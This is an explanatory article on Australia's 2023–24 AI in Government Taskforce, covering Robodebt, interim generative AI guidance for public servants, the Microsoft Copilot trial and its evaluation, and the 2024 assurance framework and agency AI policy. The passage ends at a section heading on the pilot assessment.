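# Australia's AI in Government Taskforce, 2023 to 2024

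## Why the taskforce was set up, who was on it and how it ended

The AI in Government Taskforce was a temporary group of Australian public servants who worked on how federal agencies should use artificial intelligence. It ran from 7 August 2023 to 30 June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) led it jointly. The DTA sets digital policy and standards for the rest of the federal government, and DISR leads on AI policy for the wider economy. Their audience was the Australian Public Service (APS), the staff whom federal departments and agencies employ under the Public Service Act 1999.

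The taskforce's members wrote guidance, drafted a framework for checking AI systems and supported a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but they could not make law. Robodebt and ChatGPT had both created pressure to set up the taskforce. Robodebt was a welfare scandal in which the government had used a computer system to raise false debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Public servants could open ChatGPT in a browser whether or not their agency had a policy on it.

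### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian Government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It was an example of automated decision-making, which means using a computer system, with or without AI, to make all or part of an administrative decision.

The scheme's central flaw was income averaging. Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme relied on tax office income figures that often covered a whole year. When those figures disagreed with the income the person had reported, and the person did not supply better evidence, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

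Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the $26,000 in earnings comes to $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and claimed benefits. An income of $1,000 would have reduced or eliminated the benefit, so the calculation shows an overpayment, and hence a debt, even though the person declared everything correctly. To disprove the debt, people had to find payslips or bank records, sometimes from years before.

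Averaging income gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount all year. Most people who move on and off benefits don't, so the method was especially unsuited to welfare recipients.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in June 2021, he put the unlawful debts at at least $1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of that from about 381,000 of them.

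A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, then examined how this had happened. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, delivered her report on 7 July 2023, and the government tabled it in Parliament that day, according to the Australian Government's formal response. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words ministers later quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*.

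Two of the recommendations dealt directly with automation. In one, Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. People would have a clear way to seek review of a decision, agencies would explain on their websites in plain language that they used automation and how it worked, and independent experts could inspect the business rules and algorithms. In the other, Holmes proposed a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. In November 2023, Gallagher, Shorten and colleagues announced in *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government agreed, or agreed in principle, to all 56 recommendations in the report.

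Robodebt did not use AI. It averaged income by dividing by 26, which is simple arithmetic. Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance and for the public service, said in a speech on the day she announced the taskforce that the scheme had used automated decision-making without AI, and that its lack of empathy had disastrous results. The text of the speech is in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Digital ID and AI insights*. Her written statement the same day was less precise. *Australian government sets up 6-month AI taskforce* (Hollingworth, 2023) reported that she cited the royal commission there as proof that "the unmitigated use of advanced technologies" could cause harm and undermine trust in government, although income averaging is not an advanced technology.

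The comparison with Robodebt was still relevant. Officials had let a computer apply a bad rule to a great many people at once, and had left those people to prove the computer wrong. Machine learning could make the same failure harder to spot, since nobody can read the rule being applied. In the press, InnovationAus presented the taskforce as an attempt to avoid another "robodebt-style automation fiasco". But the comparison was imperfect, because rules that apply only to AI would not have caught Robodebt, and Holmes had asked for a legal framework, which public servants writing guidance could not supply.

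### ChatGPT in the office

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it within five days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Large Language Models* (2023), a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet brief for parliamentary hearings. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Officials could use it without a procurement process, and nothing technical stopped them from pasting in a draft cabinet document.

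At first, the government as a whole had no position on generative AI, and agencies made their own rules. The Department of Home Affairs blocked open access to ChatGPT but allowed experiments case by case, according to iTnews' *Government's "interim" generative AI guide emphasises low-risk use cases*.

On 6 July 2023, the day before Holmes delivered the Robodebt report, the DTA announced interim guidance that it had developed with DISR. (The DTA's change log dates version 1.0 to 21 July.) In the announcement, the DTA described the guidance as a supplement to agencies' own policies while work continued on a common one. Chris Fechner, the DTA's chief executive, told an industry conference later that year that the guidance was there so that "you don't bleed out while you're figuring out where the hole is", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *How the Australian government is approaching AI* (2023).

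The text, the DTA's *Interim guidance for agencies on government use of generative Artificial Intelligence platforms* (2023), had four principles:

- **Responsible deployment.** Staff should use public tools only where the risk of harm was low, and should always check the output.
- **Transparency and explainability.** Staff had to be able to explain and justify their advice, and could consider marking documents that AI had helped to write.
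- **Privacy and security.** Staff had to keep classified and personal information out of the tools.
- **Accountability and human-centred decisions.** A human had to make the final decision on government advice and services.

Staff could enter government information only if it was already public or fit to be made public, and only an employee with the authority to release it could make that judgement. They could not enter classified or sensitive material "under any circumstances". The DTA also warned that a series of harmless-looking entries over several weeks might together let a provider infer something sensitive. Its reason was that the data would be held outside government and "we do not know who has access to it".

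Regardless of how they worded the prompt, staff could not use public AI tools to deliver services or make decisions, process large amounts of government data, or write code for government systems.

Three invented officials showed how this would work. Nick could ask ChatGPT for a project-plan template, but could not give it the project's name, the agency, the systems or the staff involved. Stephanie, short of time before a presentation, could get generic slide templates or put in information already on a government website. Roque, drafting an urgent tender, could ask Google's Bard about monitor resolutions but should avoid the word "tender", because the word, combined with an official email address, might reveal that the agency was about to buy something. iTnews concluded that staff could use the tools mainly as a search engine or a source of generic templates, which seems a fair reading.

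The DTA also made non-binding recommendations to agencies. According to Global Government Forum's *Australia issues guidance on how public servants can use AI in government* (2023), the DTA advised them to register and approve staff accounts and to report exceptions to it periodically by email.

One of the taskforce's first jobs was to revise the guidance. The second version, the DTA's *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023), came out on 22 November. The taskforce put two "golden rules" at the top. Staff should be able to explain, justify and own their advice and decisions, and they should assume that anything they entered into a public tool could become public. In its account of the update, the DTA suggested that anyone who memorised only one part of the guidance should choose those two rules.

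The taskforce rearranged the text below them under five headings from Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles the government had published in 2019. It added material on bias, the interests of First Nations people in data about them, and whether an older and cheaper tool might do the job better.

According to the change log in the DTA's introduction to the *Interim guidance on government use of public generative AI tools* (2023), the taskforce deleted the figure that listed unacceptable uses after feedback about its clarity and consistency. It also allowed staff to use the tools to write code, which had been forbidden, as long as someone with the right skills reviewed the code before it entered a government system. The guidance's fourth fictional official, Angus, could now use ChatGPT Plus to analyse a public dataset. Staff could therefore use the tools for more tasks,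 but the limits on what information they could enter barely changed. Those limits lasted until October 2025, when the DTA (2025) replaced the interim guidance with *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*. Under the new advice, staff may enter routine information at the OFFICIAL level if their agency allows it, but nothing marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above.

### Members and mandate

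The taskforce started on 7 August 2023, according to the DTA's *Briefing Pack 2023-24 Additional Estimates Hearing* (2024), which officials prepared for Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators question agencies about their spending and work. Gallagher and Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, announced it publicly six weeks later, on 19 September. The DTA's briefing packs list a ministerial "media drop" on 18 September, so journalists probably received the news a day early.

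Husic said the government could lead by example in using AI safely. DISR was already consulting the public on safe and responsible AI across the economy, and the taskforce was to deal with the government's own use of AI.

The taskforce had 18 secondees, public servants on loan from their home agencies, and they came from 11 APS agencies, according to the DTA's announcement of 20 September 2023. Not all of the agencies are easy to identify. Hollingworth named five that supported the two leads:

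- the Australian Taxation Office
- the Department of Finance
- the Department of Health and Aged Care
- the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry
- the Department of Home Affairs

Capital Brief's *Albanese government creates taskforce on AI use by public service* lists the same five agencies. That leaves four unnamed if the 11 include the two leads, the DTA and DISR, and six if they do not. Home Affairs is a notable inclusion because it had been among the more restrictive departments on ChatGPT. Services Australia, which runs the welfare payments at the centre of Robodebt, is not listed but may have been one of the others.

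Few of the people on the taskforce are on record. Lucy Poole, a DTA general manager who was acting as its chief executive in November 2023, led the taskforce. Garrett Kelly was an assistant director on it before moving that month to manage the Copilot trial, and later became the DTA's director of AI strategy and engagement, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial leader to direct DTA AI strategy*. The taskforce was formally co-led, but the DTA probably did most of the work. The DTA represented it publicly and provided its email address, and the agency's annual report describes the taskforce as co-led in one place and "DTA-led" in another.

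A steering committee oversaw the taskforce, which reported to the Future of Work Subcommittee. The subcommittee was made up of secretaries, the officials who head government departments. This gave the taskforce access to the top of the public service, but it had no comparable access to people outside. A reader commenting on InnovationAus objected that a team drawn only from the public sector would miss the best advice on AI ethics.

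The original mandate was broad: governance, risk management, skills, technical use and preparedness, for the whole of government, in up to six months. The DTA also set up an APS community of practice, a network that interested public servants could join by email, to inform the taskforce's work. By February 2024 the taskforce had regrouped its work under four headings:

- risk and governance
- use cases and adoption
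- sourcing and infrastructure
- capability and training

Sourcing meant choosing what to buy and from whom. In November and December 2023 the DTA, acting for the taskforce, published a request for information asking companies what generative AI services they could offer government. It counted replies from 86 vendors, 44 of them Australian. The DTA's *2024-25 Budget Estimates Briefing Pack* (2024) gives fairly general findings: practices for auditing and controlling AI were changing so fast that agencies might struggle to keep up, companies wanted more predictable regulation, and smaller firms stressed the value of equitable access to government contracts. The DTA planned to use the results in guidance on buying AI.

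Agencies were experimenting with AI before the taskforce finished. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, chose to try summarising because it looked like a low-risk test. It had a language model summarise 50 public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors scored the summaries against human ones without knowing which were which. The DTA told its executives that the model had missed nuance, included wrong or irrelevant information and sometimes overlooked the central point of a submission. The taskforce knew of several other agencies that were piloting or using AI to summarise information.

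### How it ended

The taskforce's six-month term would have ended in early February 2024 if counted from 7 August 2023, or in mid-March if counted from the ministers' announcement. The Future of Work Subcommittee extended it "into mid-2024", according to the DTA's pack for the hearing of 13 February 2024, as the group moved into what the agency called a new phase of delivery. With the extension, the taskforce also lasted through the Copilot trial, which ran from January to June.

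This is why documents from after the taskforce's planned term still describe it as active. For instance, the DTA wrote in a submission to a House of Representatives committee that the taskforce "will advise government" on the outcome of the trial, as quoted in iTnews' *DTA: AI "still fledgling and prone to disappointment"*. But the taskforce closed before the DTA published its evaluation.

In its pack for the hearing of 31 May 2024, the DTA expected the taskforce to conclude in June. The DTA's *Responsible choices*, published when it released the government's new AI policy later that year, states that the taskforce "concluded on 30 June 2024", nearly eleven months after it started. The DTA's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) lists the taskforce's main projects: the revised guidance, a draft framework for AI assurance, and support for the Copilot trial.

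The work passed to the DTA, which was by then writing a mandatory AI policy for agencies. The DTA was to consult DISR so that the rules for government matched those for the wider economy. Poole said in *Responsible choices* that the taskforce had shown the need for a centralised approach. The DTA received no additional money in the 2024–25 Budget for the measure "Supporting safe and responsible AI" and had to rely on existing APS resources.

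## The 2024 trial of Microsoft Copilot in the public service

Under the interim guidance, staff could put almost nothing from their own work into ChatGPT. The Copilot trial gave several thousand public servants an AI assistant that could search their work files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the trial on 16 November 2023, about two weeks after Microsoft put Copilot on general sale. The trial ran from 1 January to 30 June 2024.

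### What Copilot did and why the DTA chose it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. In early 2024 it could draft documents, emails and slides, summarise documents and meetings, suggest follow-up tasks and write spreadsheet formulas.

When an official typed a request, Copilot searched the emails, files, chats, calendars and meeting records that the official had permission to open. It added the relevant material to the request, sent both to a language model, and checked the answer against the agency's data-handling settings. An official could therefore ask for a summary of a long email thread without pasting it in.

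In *Appendix A*, the background chapter of the trial's evaluation, the DTA gave three reasons for choosing Copilot. It had much the same features as rival products. Agencies could get it quickly, because they already used Microsoft's office software and had a purchasing agreement with the company. It also followed existing file permissions, so staff could experiment in a controlled setting. The first reason doesn't favour Copilot over its rivals. The DTA treated Copilot as a stand-in for generative AI, but acknowledged its limits in that role and said the short timetable had narrowed the options.

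There was no open tender. InnovationAus' *Cost of APS-wide Microsoft Copilot trial grows* reported that the cost had passed the original $1.2 million and that the DTA would not reveal the price, citing commercial confidentiality. The DTA's Chris Fechner later told a Senate committee that the government had received 15% off the standard price, which iTnews' *DTA negotiates Copilot access in next Microsoft agreement* put at $44.90 per user per month. At that discount, 5,765 licences for six months would cost about $1.3 million, and 7,600 about $1.7 million. Neither sum includes staff time or the consultants' fees.

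### Who ran the trial and how they evaluated it

Several organisations shared the work:

- The DTA bought the licences, distributed them to agencies, kept a register of problems and sent out the surveys.
- Agencies decided which staff would get a licence.
- The taskforce supported the DTA, advised on the evaluation's objectives and helped design the final survey. Its members included people from Services Australia, according to the DTA's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*.
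- The Australian Centre for Evaluation, a unit of the Treasury, helped the DTA design the objectives and methods.
- Nous Group, a consulting firm, ran focus groups, analysed the data and wrote the reports.
- Microsoft trained staff and provided technical support. It also attended meetings of the trial's 14-agency board as an observer.

Microsoft called the result an "independent evaluation", which overstates its independence. The DTA ran the trial, set the objectives and issued the surveys, and it described the evaluation in its *Appendix B* as a joint effort with Nous.

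Staff volunteered or their agencies chose them, so licences were not assigned at random, and there was no comparison group. The DTA surveyed participants three times. 1,556 people answered the first survey, 1,159 answered a short "pulse" survey in May, and 831 answered the last one in July. Only 330 people answered both the first and the last. The DTA also interviewed participants from 24 agencies, and Nous held 17 focus groups and eight or nine further interviews (the summary and the full report give different numbers).

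The first survey was meant to record participants' expectations before they used Copilot, but it opened on 29 February, eight weeks after the first agencies could receive licences. Some respondents may therefore have already started using it.

The number of participants is unclear. When the DTA (2024) released the evaluation on 23 October, it reported more than 7,600 staff in over 60 agencies. The summary report published that day, the DTA's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), gives about 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. Staff may have passed licences on, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the background chapter gives 7,769 licences in almost 60 agencies. InnovationAus' *DTA in talks with Microsoft over future Copilot use* reported more than 7,700 staff from 52 agencies. Users kept joining during the trial, so 5,765 is probably an earlier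 count that nobody updated, but the evaluation does not explain the gap.

The number of participants doesn't affect the survey percentages, which have their own denominators. The last survey's 831 responses represent 14% of participants if the trial had 5,765, or 11% if it had 7,600.

### What participants reported

Most of the headline results came from the last survey. The DTA's *Employee-related outcomes* and the DTA's chapter on productivity give these figures:

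| Result | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Used Copilot at least a few times a day | 32% | 811 people |
| Used it a few times a week | 46% | 811 people |
| Worked faster | 69% | Last survey (831 people in all) |
| Produced better work | 61% | Last survey (831 people in all) |
| Could spend more time on higher-value work | 40–41% | Last survey (831 people in all) |
| Felt optimistic about Copilot | 77% | 330 people who answered both the first and last surveys |
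| Wanted to keep using it | 86% | 827 people |

Nous described the 77% both as "optimistic" and as "satisfied" and wishing to continue. The question asked people to rate their feelings from very pessimistic to very optimistic, so only the first description is right. The 86% came from a separate question about keeping Copilot, on which 5% disagreed. It was also easy to agree, since participants weren't paying for Copilot. More than a fifth of respondents used it only a few times a month or not at all.

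Participants estimated that Copilot saved them about an hour a day on each of three tasks: summarising (1.1 hours), writing first drafts (1.0) and searching for information (0.8). They chose from brackets of time such as 1–4 or 5–8, and Nous averaged the midpoints. Nous called the results a likely upper bound because they are based on the assumption that people do each task every day. In its executive summary, however, Nous made the different claim that Copilot saved about an hour "when completing one of these 3 activities".

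Checking Copilot's output took up some of the time it saved. Most focus group participants had seen it make errors or invent things, and some read every line to catch them. Participants also complained that it couldn't write in the usual style of government documents. Depending on the task, 3% to 7% of respondents said Copilot added time, and the share was highest for slides.

iTnews emphasised disappointment in iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. The DTA's data tables support part of that. Among the 330 people who answered both surveys, 25% had expected to attend fewer meetings and 12% reported doing so. Hopes of spending less time on email fell from 43% to 30%, and of finding information quickly from 72% to 64%. But on speed, 75% expected an improvement and 74% reported one, and on quality the share rose slightly, from 62% to 63%. People were disappointed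 by Copilot's effect on their working day more than by its effect on the tasks themselves.

### What the surveys can show

The surveys are decent evidence of what people used Copilot for and what annoyed them about it, but weak evidence of how much time it saved, because nobody timed the work or compared participants with similar staff who had no licence.

The participants were also not typical of the APS. In the first survey, 73% of respondents were already optimistic about Copilot and 66% were familiar with generative AI. People in IT and digital jobs made up 22% of respondents to the last survey but 5% of the APS, according to the DTA's *Download the summary Copilot trial report*. Service delivery staff made up 4% of respondents but a quarter of the APS. Five agencies supplied more than 60% of the answers.

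Nous attributed the falling response to survey fatigue and a shorter window for replies. People who had given up on Copilot may also have been less inclined to answer another survey about it. Only 1% of respondents had not used it at all. The DTA reported a margin of error within 5%, but that accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in who volunteered.

About 65% of managers thought that Copilot had helped their teams, but this is less reassuring because only about 36% in the pulse survey were confident that they could consistently tell Copilot's output from work done without it.

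Of people who had three or more forms of training, 75% felt confident using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had one. Training probably helped, but keen users may also have sought out more of it, and those who felt confident did not necessarily use Copilot well.

### The Treasury and British evaluations

The Australian Treasury (2025) later ran its own trial, giving Copilot to 218 staff from 20 May to 23 August 2024. The Australian Centre for Evaluation assessed the results. The staff were less enthusiastic than those in the wider trial. Before the trial, 6% expected Copilot to be of little or no use, and by the end, 59% had found that it was, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reported that about a quarter were using it frequently by the end.

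The Australian Treasury also surveyed the participants' managers. iStart's *Treasury Copilot trial* reported that 59% of them saw no impact on work processes, compared with 34% of participants. The managers surveyed by the DTA were much more positive, perhaps because they were taking part in the trial themselves.

Yet the Treasury also estimated that a licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for higher-value work, as reported in iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain needed*. The estimate used the salary of an APS6, the highest grade below the executive levels. It is possible to check roughly with Microsoft's list price:

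- At $44.90 a month, a licence costs about $539 a year.
- Thirteen minutes a week comes to about 11.3 hours a year.
- The licence breaks even if an hour of the official's time is worth about $48, which corresponds to a salary of about $93,000 for a 37.5-hour week.

Licence holders would therefore need to save an average of only about 0.6% of the working week to cover the licence fees. But an agency also pays for unused licences. If only a quarter of licence holders saved any time, each of them would have to save 52 minutes a week. Training, security work and support would raise the figure further. The saving also counts only if people put the time to good use, which neither Australian evaluation measured directly.

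In a 2025 evaluation, the UK's Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved with Copilot had improved productivity. The department had given out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers, and included a control group. Copilot saved small amounts of time on most tasks, especially writing, but scheduling and making images took longer. People also did some extra work only because they had Copilot. Those in the control group had not noticed their colleagues becoming more productive. A short pilot could easily miss a small effect, but the result should lower confidence that an estimated hour saved becomes an hour of extra output.

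A newer British study, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), was more favourable. It covered 3,549 staff between October 2024 and March 2025 and surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group. The department found gains in efficiency, job satisfaction and perceived quality, as Smith reported in *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. However, the department still relied on self-reports and did not assign licences at random.

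### Problems during the trial

Copilot followed file permissions, which was one of the DTA's reasons for choosing it. But agencies had often set those permissions badly. If someone had saved a sensitive document in a folder that the whole department could open, Copilot could find it in seconds for a colleague who might never have found it otherwise. Participants reported seeing documents they should not have had access to, and one blamed their agency's poor management of SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, rather than Copilot.

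Copilot's transcription of meetings caused legal and social problems. Staff did not know whether the public could request the transcripts under freedom of information law. Two focus group participants feared that people would speak less openly if transcripts could be requested, and two worried that a transcript might attribute words to the wrong person. Others felt under pressure to agree to recording. Some agencies banned transcription.

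It was also unclear who would be at fault if a sensitive file accidentally ended up in a public document: the person who stored it badly, the person who used Copilot, or the manager who approved the result. Everyone in the focus groups agreed that users were ultimately accountable, but they could not say how this would apply to a user who couldn't check where the material came from.

The DTA's *Unintended outcomes* reports wider concerns raised by participants and agencies. Note-taking and summarising are common tasks in junior and administrative jobs, which are an important way into the public service for women and other groups. If Copilot did those tasks, there might be fewer such jobs. Some participants feared that staff would lose the ability to write or construct an argument. Others noticed that Copilot misspelt First Nations words and names. Many of these points came from two or three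 people in a focus group, so they show that a problem could arise but are weak evidence of how common it was.

Two participants worried about dependence on Microsoft. Copilot required a Microsoft 365 licence and fitted so easily into the existing software that agencies might keep it even if a better product appeared. Information Age reported in August 2024 that Fechner had denied at a hearing that the trial would "lock in" the public service. He told the same hearing that the government held about 180,000 Microsoft licences that Copilot was built to extend, and the DTA was already negotiating to include Copilot in its next agreement with the company. Such an agreement would make Copilot the easiest option for agencies to buy, though it wouldn't require them to buy it.

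### The recommendations, and Copilot since the trial

The DTA's *Executive summary* lists eight recommendations in three groups:

- On implementation, agencies should choose a product that suits their work, configure their systems and permissions safely, train staff for their particular jobs and appoint "champions" to promote the tools. The APS should also give clear guidance on consent, disclaimers and accountability.
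- To encourage adoption, agencies should study their workflows for further uses and share what they find.
- To manage risk, the APS should monitor the effects of generative AI, including on its workforce.

The adoption group assumes that more use would be better, which the trial hadn't established. The DTA did not endorse buying Copilot. When asked whether Copilot's benefits outweighed its costs, it replied in its *Copilot trial evaluation briefing* that the evaluation had not assessed this across government and that agencies should consider the costs. According to the DTA's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial* (2024), officials at the industry briefing said agencies were responsible for how they chose to adopt generative AI.

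These results describe several versions of a 2024 product. Copilot ran on a customised GPT-3.5 model until May, when Microsoft moved it to GPT-4 Turbo, which could handle much longer requests and answers. Microsoft released 60 updates during the trial and evaluation, and agencies installed them at different times or not at all. The complaints about accuracy and Excel are poor guides to the versions that staff use in 2026. A stronger model doesn't fix an agency's file permissions, so the problem of badly secured files is more likely to have persisted.

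Agencies bought many Copilot licences after the trial. In August 2026, iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* counted about 29,000 paid licences across 67 federal bodies, based on their answers to questions by Senator Jane Hume. That is roughly four or five times the size of the trial, depending on the count used for the trial. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and the health department were among the largest customers. Some agencies also had access to rival products. The Attorney-General's Department had 652 licences for Google's Gemini Notebook, and the DTA was running a small trial of Anthropic's Claude.

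The count of paid licences excludes staff who use Copilot Chat, a more basic tool. The Department of Education had made Copilot Chat available to all its staff by April 2026, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*, an automated reading of the department's public statements. The licence count also doesn't measure how often staff use Copilot or what agencies get for the money. The DTA had no plans for further whole-of-government trials when iTnews covered the Treasury's findings.

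## The assurance framework, agency policy and pilot assessment of 2024

The Copilot trial covered a single product. During 2024, officials also produced three documents on how government should manage AI of any kind:

- the National Framework for the Assurance of AI in Government, which federal, state and territory ministers agreed in June
- the Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, which took effect in September
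- a pilot assurance framework, which the DTA tested with volunteer agencies from September to November

AI assurance means checking that an AI system is lawful, safe and working as expected, and providing evidence of this. The taskforce's clearest contribution was the pilot framework, which the DTA says the taskforce drafted. Only the policy was binding, and it required fairly little of agencies.

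### The National Framework

Work on the national framework began in June 2023, before the taskforce existed, when the ministers in charge of data and digital government across Australia agreed to seek a consistent approach to AI. A working group chaired by the Commonwealth and New South Wales then spent nearly a year developing the framework. Ministers released it in Darwin on 21 June 2024, nine days before the taskforce closed.

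The DTA (2024) named the working group, but not the taskforce, in its description of how governments wrote the framework. Lucy Poole, who led the taskforce, also co-chaired the working group. Other taskforce members may have contributed, but the DTA didn't record any contribution from them.

The working group started from New South Wales' 2022 framework. The state was the first to require internal assessments of government AI projects, with external reviews for projects above set risk thresholds, according to iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework*. The national framework doesn't make these assessments or reviews mandatory. Under it, governments "should consider" review bodies or risk committees for high-risk uses, but each one decides how to apply the framework within its own laws and policies. The nine governments probably would not have agreed to mandatory requirements.

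The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) contains 27 practices under the eight AI Ethics Principles. DISR and Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, had developed the principles. The table gives one practice for each principle.

| Principle | Meaning | Example of a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | AI should benefit people, society and the environment | Record the purpose and consider alternatives to AI |
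| Human-centred values | AI should respect human rights, diversity and autonomy | Involve people with different experiences, including marginalised people |
| Fairness | AI should be accessible and should not discriminate unfairly | Decide what "fair" means for the particular use |
| Privacy protection and security | AI should respect privacy and protect data | Check that any use of personal information is necessary and proportionate |
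| Reliability and safety | AI should work reliably for its intended purpose | Be ready to switch the system off quickly |
| Transparency and explainability | People should know when AI significantly affects them | Keep a register of AI uses |
| Contestability | People should be able to challenge AI that significantly affects them | Provide timely review by a human |
| Accountability | Identifiable people should answer for the results | Train staff to understand the system's limits |

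Some of the practices are more demanding than these summaries suggest. For example, if a government can't fully explain how a system reaches its results, it should weigh that against the benefits. If it goes ahead, it should record its reasons and supervise the system more closely.

The framework also has five "cornerstones", which support all the practices:

- **Governance.** Policy or business areas should lead AI projects, with support from technologists, and agency leaders should know which uses they are accountable for.
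- **Data governance.** Data should be accurate, reliable and representative.
- **A risk-based approach.** Governments should judge each use separately and save the heaviest checks for the riskiest.
- **Standards.** Where practical, governments should follow recognised technical standards, such as the international standard for managing AI systems.
- **Procurement.** Contracts should make clear who is accountable and require proof of testing, and governments should avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

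The assurance framework is mostly advice. It uses "will" for governments' compliance with human rights, anti-discrimination, privacy and administrative law, which was already required, and "should" for nearly everything else.

### The policy for federal agencies

Katy Gallagher and Ed Husic launched the federal policy in August 2024, and it took effect on 1 September. The DTA wrote the policy and published it about six weeks after the taskforce closed. The taskforce probably influenced it, since the DTA had co-led the group, but the DTA doesn't say which parts came from the taskforce. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that the DTA, in evidence to a parliamentary committee, listed the policy among its responses to the Copilot trial's recommendations. The policy had taken effect seven weeks before the DTA published those recommendations.

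The DTA's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2024), version 1.1, binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are federal bodies, such as departments, that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The government also encouraged corporate entities to follow it. The policy does not cover AI in the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community. Brookes pointed out in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that this excluded dozens of bodies, many of them likely to use AI for high-risk purposes.

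The DTA took its definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Under that definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, text, advice or a decision. A program that only applies a prewritten formula arguably infers nothing, so the policy would probably not have covered Robodebt. But the boundary is unclear, and some agencies later told the DTA that the definition could include old rules-based systems that nobody would normally call AI.

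Under the national framework's more practical test, governments could apply their assurance process whenever a project team, a vendor or the public believed a project used AI.

#### What agencies had to do

The policy had two mandatory requirements. By 30 November 2024, each agency had to name one or more accountable officials responsible for carrying out the policy. By 28 February 2025, it had to publish a transparency statement about how it used AI. The DTA issued a standard to explain each requirement.

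An agency could choose one official, give the job to the chair of a committee or split it among several people. Under the DTA's *Standard for accountable officials*, they had to:

- oversee the agency's implementation of the policy
- notify the DTA of new high-risk use cases
- act as the agency's contact for AI coordination across government
- take part in cross-government forums
- keep up with changes to the requirements

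The policy did not make accountable officials responsible for their agency's AI systems or answerable when one went wrong, though an agency could add that duty.

Under the transparency requirement, agencies had to explain their general approach to adopting and using AI, but they did not have to list every system. Information Age's *Government agencies to outline AI use* overstated the requirement by describing it as "the public documentation of all AI usage".

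The policy strongly recommended basic AI training for all staff and further training for those who bought, developed or deployed AI. It asked agencies only to consider keeping an internal register of their AI uses and joining the assurance pilot. An agency could therefore comply without training anyone or knowing everything its staff used AI for.

#### How the risk matrix worked

To help agencies decide what counted as high-risk, the DTA supplied a matrix in the DTA's *Risk assessment for use of AI*. Officials estimate how likely a harm is and how serious its consequences would be, on a five-step scale: insignificant, minor, moderate, major or severe. The two estimates together give the rating:

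| If the harm is | Risk is low when consequences are | Risk is medium when they are | Risk is high when they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | (never low) | Insignificant or minor | Moderate or worse |
| Likely | (never low) | Moderate or less | Major or severe |
| Possible | Insignificant | Minor or moderate | Major or severe |
| Unlikely | Insignificant or minor | Moderate or major | Severe |
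| Rare | Moderate or less | Major or severe | (never high) |

Suppose an agency wants to use AI to sort applications for emergency payments by urgency. If the system wrongly put an application at the back of the queue, a family could go without money for weeks. The agency considers that a major consequence and thinks such a mistake is possible, so the risk is high and the accountable official must notify the DTA.

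The agency then decides to have a staff member read every application the system marks as less urgent. The agency now thinks the mistake is unlikely, so the risk falls to medium and no notice is due.

This is a proper use of the matrix, because agencies were supposed to take their safeguards into account. But the DTA might never hear about a system that was safe only while its safeguards worked. If the staff member grew tired and started skimming the applications, the risk could become high again without anyone noticing.

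Agencies also did not have to use the matrix. The DTA listed ten example risks, from unfair discrimination to copyright problems, but let each agency decide which risks to assess and also referred agencies to their own risk management methods. Agencies had to notify the DTA of any high-risk use, but two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether the same system was high-risk.

The official had to email the DTA the type of AI, its intended application, the reasons for the rating and any sensitivities. The DTA wanted to keep track of high-risk uses across government and help develop ways to manage them. The notice was not a request for approval and was "not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case".

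### The pilot assurance framework

The policy dealt mainly with agencies as a whole, while the pilot framework dealt with individual uses of AI, such as summarising meetings. The framework was essentially a long form with guidance on how to fill it in. The completed form was an impact assessment, which recorded the risks of a particular use and how the agency would manage them.

The taskforce drafted the form and its guidance over several rounds of consultation with agencies, according to *Context, data and rationale*, a chapter of the DTA's report on the pilot. The DTA then ran the pilot. The same chapter puts the number of agencies that seconded staff to the taskforce at 12, one more than the DTA announced in 2023.

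#### Which use cases needed an assessment

Agencies did not need to assess early experiments that committed them to nothing and put nobody at risk. Once a project had reached the design stage, the DTA considered it covered if at least one of these applied:

- It would cost more than $10 million over its lifetime.
- It could cause more than insignificant harm.
- It would materially influence decisions affecting people, organisations or the environment.
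- It might deal directly with the public or produce material for publication without human review.
- The DTA decided that it should be covered.

#### The screening and the full assessment

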